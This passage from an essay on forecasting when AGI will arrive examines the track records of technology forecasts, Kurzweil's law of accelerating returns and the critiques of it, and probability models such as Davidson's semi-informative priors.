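These arguments are good reasons to doubt confident claims that AGI is distant, but they do not show that it is close. The examples also can't show how often experts are surprised, because they are a biased selection. People retell the story of Rutherford because it ended in a surprise, and they rarely tell stories about physicists who correctly said that an idea would not work, or about forecasts that came true on schedule.

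It also leaves out inventions that never came. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay looked back at forecasts from the 1960s. He found that projecting the then-recent pace of change would have overestimated progress in materials, transport and drugs by a wide margin, and underestimated it only in electronics. Few writers draw lessons about prediction from inventions that are still missing, such as undersea colonies.

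Yudkowsky claimed only that an invention feels much the same to an expert whether it is two years away or fifty, not that it arrives in two years whenever an expert says fifty. His claim is weaker and more plausible, but two anecdotes are not enough to establish it. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) studied a larger sample of American predictions. He found that predictions of change and predictions of no change did not differ significantly in accuracy, and that expertise helped little at best. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so.

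### Sudden jumps in technology

Measuring many technologies over time is another way to avoid relying on famous stories. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020). The researchers looked for discontinuities, points where progress ran far ahead of its earlier trend, and measured them in years. If a record had risen by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, they would count a jump of 95 years, because the same rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate.

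The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, 39 of which were equal to at least a hundred. Many trends were too short or irregular for a jump to mean much, but ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

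Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives had improved over about a thousand years from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which put them roughly seven thousand years ahead of the trend. Nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend for chemical explosives.

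High-temperature superconductors are a similar case. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists took the 1957 theory of superconductivity to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and the next year they found another superconductor that worked above 90 kelvin.

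But most of the ten events had little to do with a new scientific idea. The list includes an Egyptian pyramid and a ship, the *Great Eastern*, that weighed about five times as much as any before it. Grace suspects that the ship existed mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. She also describes jumps that people could have predicted. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, only slightly faster than the best liners, and could not cross an ocean. Sixteen years later, when aircraft could finally cross the Atlantic without stopping, they were about four times as fast as the liners. A forecaster could have predicted that jump from the trends in aircraft range and speed, but not from past records for crossing the Atlantic.

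Some important new ideas produced little or no jump. Penicillin did not make syphilis deaths in the United States fall suddenly below their trend, partly because an earlier drug already worked. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to adopt deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the contest's trend. That trend was based on only two earlier years, so it is weak evidence. Chess program ratings, which cover more than thirty years, are better evidence of smooth progress in AI, at least on one task.

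So a new idea is neither necessary nor sufficient to break a trend. Grace says it is an open question whether jumps come more often from insights than from "turning known cranks of progress". The study compares history with trend lines that researchers drew afterwards, and a forecaster at the time might have drawn a different line or measured something else.

### Scoring old forecasts

Other researchers have checked lists of old forecasts against what happened. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It describes a hundred innovations as "very likely" before the end of the century.

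Richard Albright evaluated the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated the success of each forecast on a five-point scale. By their average ratings, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The figure was about 80% for computers and communications, and below about 50% for every other field. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because, in 1967, its capabilities were already rising steadily and its costs were falling steadily.

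Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, considered whether they really meant that so many would come true. He noticed that they also listed "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour, or about 83%. They must therefore have considered the first hundred innovations more than 83% likely, so they were badly overconfident.

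Carie Mullins, an engineer at the firm Bryce Space and Technology, used a wider range of documents in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Her team took 769 forecasts, each for at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports on technology, population, energy and other subjects. They could check 435 of the forecasts and used 423 in their statistics. They counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the stated date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was therefore correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

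Her team found that forecasts at every range beat uninformed guesses, and that forecasts based on trends beat those based on expert opinion. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead did no worse than shorter ones, but the scoring rule allows them larger errors. A thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success. The study is not fully independent of Albright's, because *The Year 2000* is one of the 16 reports.

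*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the most optimistic result. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020, some from policy reports and some from a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a working system that had passed its tests. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

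Kott and Perconti's figure is much higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues reported in 2013 for technology forecasts of eleven years or more, partly because the two studies used different scoring rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near the stated year. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, even if it had arrived in 2005. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and left out vague statements. Similarly, a forecast of "AGI by 2040" is much easier to satisfy than a forecast of "AGI in 2040".

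Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious limitation: they scored only the technologies that forecasters had mentioned, so an invention that nobody foresaw could not lower the score. Physicists' forecasts from 1930 could have received excellent scores by this method without mentioning the atomic bomb.

These studies cannot show whether forecasters' probabilities were any good either, because long-range forecasters in the past rarely said how confident they were, as Muehlhauser reported in a later essay for Open Philanthropy.

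None of the studies separates forecasts of inventions that needed a new idea from forecasts of inventions that needed more work on a known one. Albright sorted his forecasts by field, and Kott and Perconti sorted theirs by military use. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast, including its method and subject, but not whether an idea was missing. An earlier study by her firm came closer because it recorded the technology's maturity, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Maturity is only a rough substitute for this distinction, since a young technology may need only more funding rather than a new idea.

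The highest- and lowest-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list hint at what such a comparison might find. The judges' four highest-rated forecasts concerned cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts and uses for lasers. In 1967 engineers already had working computers, satellites and lasers. Two of the four lowest-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, and nobody knew how to make a person hibernate. This pattern fits Larson's view. But another of the lowest-rated forecasts was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, which governments already knew how to do and had begun to test. It failed for other reasons, including radioactive fallout.

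Eight forecasts are too few to settle anything. Sorting a whole list by whether ideas were still missing would be hard to do fairly, because the judge would know which ideas each invention turned out to need and the forecaster did not. In 1901, for example, Wilbur Wright could not have said whether he was missing an idea or only needed better measurements.

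## Kurzweil's reply from long-run trends

Ray Kurzweil accepts that AGI will require new inventions. He thinks people can still forecast its arrival, because computing has improved at a steady pace through one unforeseen invention after another. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) writes that he started collecting figures on that pace as an inventor. He had concluded that most inventions fail because they come too early or too late, and he wanted to know what computers would be able to do by the time he finished a project.

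### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially across successive inventions. Something grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, for example by doubling every year. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes this growth to feedback. Engineers use their best tools, such as computers, to design better ones, and then use those to design the next.

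No single method can improve forever. Kurzweil describes each method's progress as an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens as the method nears its limits. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller. As that limit approached, Kurzweil argues, researchers had more reason to look for a replacement, and computer makers moved to transistors. Transistors then began their own S-curve. If each new curve steepens at about the time the old one flattens, the overall curve stays exponential.

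His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he worked out how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. In *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002), he lists in order the five technologies these machines used. The examples come from his 2001 essay.

| Technology | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
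| Electromechanical calculators | The machines that processed the US census of 1890 |
| Relays | "Robinson", a British wartime code-breaking machine |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election |
| Transistors | The computers used in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power that a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate was also growing. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of the five technologies.

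Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Computer makers now stack memory chips, but they have not replaced silicon with nanotubes. Much of the extra computation for AI has come from graphics chips, which are silicon chips that do many calculations at once. Kurzweil's argument from long-run trends does not depend on naming the right replacement, since he says that nobody can predict which project or technical standard will prevail.

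Kurzweil compares technological progress with a gas. Nobody can predict where one molecule will go, but a physicist can predict the pressure of the whole gas very accurately. Similarly, he wrote in 2011, individual projects and inventors are unpredictable, while price and capacity follow "remarkably predictable paths". The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes this passage at length.

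This is a good answer to MacIntyre's argument about the wheel. An engineer in 1950 could not have predicted the integrated circuit without having the idea, but he could have extended the trend in the price of a calculation to 1970, because "calculations a second for $1,000" describes what a machine does without specifying how it works.

The comparison with a gas is less convincing. Physicists can rely on averages because a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and chance differences among so many almost cancel out. Thousands of computing projects may be enough to average out the variation in small improvements, but Kurzweil's chart contains only four changes from one technology to the next, which is weak evidence that a fifth will come on time.

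The comparison also applies only to totals. A physicist who knows the pressure in a room cannot predict when a particular molecule will reach the door. If AGI depends on one idea, such as Larson's missing commonsense component, predicting when someone will have it is like predicting when that molecule will arrive. Kurzweil's comparison fits much better if any of a hundred different ideas would do.

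### Doubts about the curve

Kurzweil gives a small mathematical model of the feedback. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself:

dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. When he adds the assumption that spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises.

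The model assumes that new knowledge stays equally easy to find as knowledge accumulates. If discoveries instead get harder, so that knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to its square root, then W rises only with the square of time, which in the long run is much slower than any exponential. W would still grow exponentially if spending did, but only while spending kept growing that way. A smooth curve in the past therefore doesn't show that ideas have stayed equally easy to find.

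The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen data points that fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more machines, and asked whether Lanier thought some calculator from 1901 could outperform the computers of 2001. The fact that none could doesn't show that the growth was smooth or that it was still speeding up.

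Dan Luu, a computer engineer, argues in his essay *Futurist predictions* that the speeding up was largely an artefact of how Kurzweil fitted his curve. Kurzweil used a series of silicon chips and one much older machine, which bent the curve upwards at the modern end. Luu recalls that chip engineers of the time expected the recent burst of speed to be temporary and knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the same gains in performance. He says that undergraduates were taught this, and that Kurzweil missed it because he looked at the shape of the curve and not at what produced it.

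Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, objects in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that there are no real exponentials, only S-curves. Kurzweil agrees that computing as a whole has physical limits, but in 2010 he calculated that it would not reach them until late this century. His forecast for 2029 only requires that the curve not flatten before 2029.

Kurzweil has also narrowed the law. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology, but by 2010 he limited it to information technologies. Some people had asked where the eight-blade razors were if everything improves exponentially, and he answered that shavers "are not (yet) an information technology". The narrower law fits better with Albright's finding that forecasts from 1967 did well for computers and communications but poorly in other fields. But Kurzweil now counts medicine and the understanding of the brain as information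 technologies, and neither has a measure of progress as clear as calculations per dollar.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2029

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, Kurzweil has often given 2029 as the year when AI will match people at everything they do. He reaches the date by estimating separately when the hardware and the software will be ready.

For the hardware, he needed the number of calculations a brain does in a second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and by 200 calculations a second in each connection, which makes 2 × 10^16. He then fitted a formula to his chart for the number of calculations a second that $1,000 would buy in a given year:

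10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 billion for 2000. It reaches 2 × 10^16 late in 2023, the year in which Kurzweil predicted $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain.

He expected a supercomputer to have that capacity by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia reached it in 2012. His forecast for cheap computers was much less accurate. In 2023 Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card with a list price of about $1,600, could do about 8 × 10^13 standard calculations a second. At that price, $1,000 bought roughly 1/400 of the computing power Kurzweil had predicted. Neural networks can work with less precise arithmetic, which the card does several times faster, but that makes up only part of the difference.

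The brain estimate is uncertain as well. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations a second, based on computer models of parts of the brain. He had argued in 2001 that errors in the estimate hardly matter, because at the rate of growth he expected in computing power, a hundredfold error moves the date by only about six years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years instead, the same error moves the date by about thirteen years.

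Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and said that people would also have to find the software of intelligence. His main proposal was to copy the brain's design. Researchers would cut a frozen brain into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection, or scan living brains in finer and finer detail. They would then work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. In 2006 he expected them to understand the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. With cheap hardware in the early 2020s and the software by about 2026, a date of 2029 leaves a few years to combine them.

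The price trend covers only the hardware. It may show when a brain's worth of calculation will become cheap, but a computer can do 2 × 10^16 calculations a second without producing anything useful. Kurzweil's chart is therefore consistent with McCarthy's view that only the ideas were missing. Kurzweil relied on the rising resolution of brain scanners to get from computation to intelligence. A sharper picture of the brain helps, but researchers can see a connection between neurons without knowing what it does.

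Brain research has fallen well behind Kurzweil's schedule. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Kurzweil can reply that he never called brain research the only route. In 2006 he described it as something like an existence proof, meaning that it showed at least one way to get the software in time.

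In 2001 Kurzweil also foresaw another route, predicting that computers would read and model documents by the second decade of the century and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This fairly describes how developers began training language models in the late 2010s, though people dispute how much the models understand.

### Kelly's objection

Kurzweil gives a later date, 2045, for what he calls the singularity, when machines will improve so quickly that people without artificial enhancements can't follow. The writer Kevin Kelly objected in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve contains no such moment. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks flat for a long time and then shoots up near the right-hand edge. Extending the graph by ten years makes the old steep part look flat and puts a new steep part at the new edge. Kelly concluded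 that people at any time in history, including Benjamin Franklin, could have drawn the graph and decided that the singularity was about to happen.

Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but argued that a doubling matters more when what doubles is already large. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the internet grew just as smoothly from 10 million to 80 million, and the effects were enormous. He used "singularity" to mean something like the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past, not a point where growth becomes infinite.

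Kelly is right that the curve has no special point, but this objection weakens Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI less than his 2045 date for the singularity. A child's growth chart has no special point either, yet her parents can estimate when she will reach the light switch if they know how high it is. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity is meant to provide the equivalent of that height for AGI. Kelly's more serious objection to the AGI date is that Kurzweil's comparison of neurons with transistors is "very crude".

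Kelly also doubted that people are necessarily clever enough to build something cleverer than themselves. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant, but it cannot make a mind better than its own. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack what a species needs to create technology, including a suitable thumb, whereas people had already begun to model parts of their own brains.

### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

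In October 2011 Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that people might build superhuman machines one day, but expected it to take a very long time. They pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is an extrapolation from past rates of progress, not a law of physics, and that such laws "will work until they don't".

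Allen and Greaves argued mainly that running today's programs faster would not make them intelligent, and that people would need a scientific understanding of human thought before they could write better ones. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) describes their argument as a choice of three ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long.

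Allen and Greaves expected understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more and more specialised knowledge, and their theories get more complicated. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves said this was happening with the brain, where a closer look reveals more variation between neurons and makes the structure harder to understand. In terms of Kurzweil's model, they were saying that each piece of knowledge makes the next one harder to get.

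Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, since a scan shows the parts but not how they behave together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts the critics' example of a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. The critics also saw no sign that AI research, the attempt to build intelligence from scratch, was speeding up exponentially.

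They also came close to Larson's argument when they wrote that truly significant conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". They based this on the history of science, not logic. Neuroscientists had made their big discoveries irregularly, including the discovery that connections between neurons can grow stronger with use. This claim is weaker than Larson's, because irregular events can still have an average rate.

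Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, since the article cited only the 2001 essay. He used the comparison with a gas to argue that a law can be reliable without being a law of physics. Allen had remarked that such laws work until they don't, and Kurzweil answered that Allen had confused one technology with the longer trend. Progress with vacuum tubes did stop, and the approaching limit pushed researchers towards the next technology.

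That is true of computing, but a strong incentive to find a replacement does not guarantee success. Airlines wanted faster planes after the 1960s, but passengers still cross the Atlantic at about the same speed as they did then.

Kurzweil argued that Allen was wrong to treat every structure in the brain as unique, because the instructions for growing a brain have to fit in the genome. He put the brain's share of the genome at tens of millions of bytes after removing repetition. That is far too little to specify 100 trillion connections one by one, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising units. People also learn a great deal after birth, but an AI system can learn too.

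The argument does limit how much there is to discover. It is much less useful for predicting how long discovery will take, because even a short description, such as Einstein's E = mc², can be very hard to find. The genome also operates inside a living cell, so someone who had only the sequence would still have to learn how the cell turns it into a brain.

Finally, Kurzweil said he wanted to learn how the brain's parts process information and borrow their methods, not simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He added that AI researchers had made much of their progress without knowing how the brain does similar things. Later progress in AI supports this part of his reply. Allen and Greaves had written that Kurzweil's timeline would "absolutely require" much faster progress in understanding every facet of the brain. Developers have since built language models that write, translate and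 program without anyone having to explain human thought first. Allen and Greaves could still turn out to be right about AGI if language models prove unable to reach it.

AI Impacts thought the article lacked evidence for its main claims. Allen and Greaves said that brain science and AI were moving slowly and had far to go, but without some measure of the speed and the remaining distance, nobody can tell whether progress will be too slow for 2045. Kurzweil's case for the software has the same weakness, because he could measure the resolution of brain scanners but had no measure of how well anyone understood the brain.

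### How graders have scored his predictions

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to believe him. The best-known test concerns the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In his own review, he counted 147 predictions and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that he and his admirers quote.

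He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but was likely to within a couple of years. He defended this by saying that his predictions were for whole decades, not single years. One of them was a supercomputer that did 20 million billion calculations a second.

Others have reached very different results. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, recruited volunteers through LessWrong to judge the predictions for 2009, and reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that they found about as many right as wrong. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the same book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. The 34 volunteers who returned assessments judged statements clearly false more than half the time.

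Luu gave Kurzweil a score of only 7%, based on a list of predictions on Wikipedia that an article had cited to support the 86% figure. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* had also found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong. One of them was that the economy would keep expanding, but 2009 was a year of deep recession.

The graders differ partly because they counted different things. In an earlier assessment of the same book, printed in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions instead of 147. He graded 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, for a total of 94%. The percentage depends on whether a sentence that predicts several things is counted as one prediction or several.

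Kurzweil also interprets his own predictions generously. He predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct, citing examples such as music players worn as pins and a jacket with many pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. These readings are defensible if "computer" means any device with a processor in it, but few readers in 1999 would have understood the word that way.

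A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that both sides also get the facts wrong. Volunteers may not know about the latest products, while Kurzweil tends to think new products are more advanced and more widespread than they are. Luu similarly accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up." In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his forecast of a rise of more than a year every year to 2029.

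Armstrong's volunteers were numerous and had no stake in the result, so their scores are probably the fairest. Getting about half right ten years ahead is respectable for such specific predictions. The poorer result for 2019 gives more reason to doubt a forecast first made thirty years in advance.

None of these scores measures how well Kurzweil forecasts inventions that need a new idea. Many of the predictions were for smaller or more common versions of things that already existed in the 1990s. The closest thing to a test is his 1980s forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. But chess programs play better when they can examine more positions, so faster hardware led fairly directly to better play. Nobody knew in advance that general intelligence would depend on computation in the same way.

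### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their combined stake of $20,000 will go, with interest, to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions, and that a machine could not learn enough from text to pass as human.

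They negotiated a much harder version of the test than most. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with the computer and with three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and also do well when the judges rank all four participants by how human they seem. In 2025 Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The conversations in that study lasted only five minutes, and the judges compared GPT-4.5 with one person at a time.

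Kurzweil kept both of his dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). By then 2029 no longer seemed extreme compared with some other forecasts, but he had reached it by different reasoning. Cheap hardware and brain research had both fallen behind his schedule, which by his original argument should have pushed the date back. Faster progress on language models may have made up for the delay. If so, the date could prove right even though much of his argument for it was wrong.

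Kurzweil has already considered losing the bet. In a film he made about the singularity, a computer character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that case Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil says his view of the future would still have been essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. Mullins's 30% rule would support him, since under that rule a forecast made in 2002 for 2029 is correct if the event happens by 2037.

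## Probability models that allow for missing breakthroughs

Kurzweil's trend lines cover the price of computing but not the arrival of ideas. A forecaster who wants to allow for missing ideas can ask how often people solve similar problems and how long they have failed to solve this one. Answering these questions doesn't require describing the missing idea, so Popper's argument does not rule it out.

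### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the chance is the same every day and that she initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80% after three sunrises and 99.9% after a thousand.

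*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied Laplace's rule of succession to AGI by counting each year without it as a failure. The count started in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

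Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Anyone who knew how ambitious research projects usually go would have guessed far lower. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. It falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

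His solution was to replace Laplace's 50% with a lower starting probability, p, for the first year. It is as if people had already made 1/p attempts before the work began and succeeded once. After n real years of failure, the record shows one success in 1/p + n attempts, so:

chance of success next year = 1/(1/p + n)

chance of success within m years = m/(1/p + n + m − 1)

Suppose p is 1/300 and researchers have failed for seventy years, from 1956 to 2025. The chance that they fail again next year is 369/370, the chance for the year after that is 370/371, and so on up to 378/379 in the tenth year. The product of these fractions is 369/379, the chance that they fail in all ten years. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%. If p is 1/50, it is 10/129, or about 7.8%.

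A starting probability of 1/300 means that, before anyone began working on AGI, it had an even chance of arriving within about 300 years. The full model also has a setting for how quickly failure should change that estimate, but it makes little difference to these figures within the range Davidson thought reasonable.

### Choosing the starting probability

To choose p, Davidson looked at four groups of achievements that resemble AGI in some way.

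| Group | Suggested chance in the first year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
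| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the group he found most informative, he listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out the fields that failed, he also gave the more cautious figure of 1/300. For technologies under development in 2020, he set a ceiling by asking how many the same method would predict for the next decade. If it predicted several world-changing inventions every ten years, the starting probability was too high.

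Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, which put the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 at 4%. His central estimate rose to 8% when he measured effort by the growth of AI research instead of by calendar time, and to about 15% when he used the computation in the largest training run.

He then combined the three measures and gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The 2036 estimate ranged from 1% with pessimistic choices throughout to 18% with optimistic ones.

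These figures deliberately leave out everything known about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what a person should believe after spending the years since 1956 in isolation, hearing only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He offered the answer as a starting point that should be adjusted up or down in light of other evidence. He calculated that his 8% would drop to 4.6% for readers who thought AGI impossible before the end of 2025. AGI in his sense, a machine that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person and as cheaply, did not arrive by then.

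### When several ideas are missing

AGI may need more than one new idea. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that breakthroughs arrive at random but at a steady average rate, as calls do at a switchboard. If forecasters expect λ breakthroughs in some period, the chance of getting at least k of them is:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

At one breakthrough every five years, λ is 2 for the next ten years. At one every ten years, it is 1.

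| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within ten years, at one every five years | Chance within ten years, at one every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 3 | 32% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.4% |

The result of the calculation depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are needed, which Larson says nobody knows. He writes of one missing component, but building it would take an unknown number of ideas. If no ideas are missing, the calculation no longer limits the date, which then depends on engineering and money.

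A forecaster who doesn't know how many breakthroughs are missing can assign a probability to each possible number. If she thinks every number from one to five is equally likely, and expects a breakthrough every five years on average, she should put the chance of artificial general intelligence within ten years at about 40%. She has not measured those probabilities, and Larson could object that she has no basis for them. But anyone who puts the chance below 10% at this rate has to believe that at least five breakthroughs are probably still missing, and should be able to give a reason.

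The rate of breakthroughs is also uncertain, because people disagree about what counts as one. Counting the success of deep learning in 2012, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 could give a rate of one every five years, but a stricter judge might count only one of the three.

The calculation also assumes that every breakthrough is useful. Researchers could have three excellent ideas about recognising images while AGI still needs an idea about memory. Davidson tried a stricter version, in which AGI needs particular pieces and each has to be found separately. He gave each piece Laplace's generous 50% chance in 1956, and supposed that one, two or three pieces were still missing in 2020. The chance of finding them all by 2036 was 20% for one missing piece, 4% for two and 0.8% for three. The chances of finding them all by 2120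 were 61%, 37% and 22%.

Those low figures depend on treating the pieces as completely independent. Davidson pointed out that even if researchers had found 997 of a thousand pieces, the last three would still count as very hard in the model, because nobody had found them in 64 years. In reality, finding 997 pieces would be an excellent reason to expect to find the rest.

He got a quite different result when he assumed only that something was still missing in 2020, without saying how much. With the overall chance of success in the first hundred years held fixed, going from one required piece to two raised his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%. A project that needs several pieces is very unlikely to succeed in its early decades, so more of the fixed hundred-year probability falls in later ones. The fact that AGI needs many ideas is therefore a weak reason to expect a long wait from now, and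 a critic who expects one needs evidence that many of those ideas are still missing.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics is one of the few fields in which the rate of intellectual success has been measured. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. To account for unsolved conjectures as well as solved ones, the researchers used a method from medical statistics for estimating survival while some patients are still alive.

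A study of notable mathematical conjectures found that mathematicians resolve about half of them within roughly a century of posing them. The best-fitting curve had a half-life of 117 years, which implies that an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year, or nearly 6% over ten years. Davidson took his figure of 1/170 from this annual chance.

The curve also implies a constant hazard rate, meaning that a conjecture open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. This is odd, because conjectures surely differ in difficulty, and those that stay open for a century should mostly be the hard ones. Davidson's formula lowers the chance of success after each failure for that reason. Perhaps growing numbers of mathematicians and better tools have offset the difficulty of the remaining conjectures. But Bergal also warns that people may be more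 likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, which would make old conjectures look easier than they were.

Other biases could push the estimate the opposite way. Conjectures may become famous because they are hard, in which case the half-life for ordinary ones would be shorter. There is also very little data on conjectures that have been open for several centuries.

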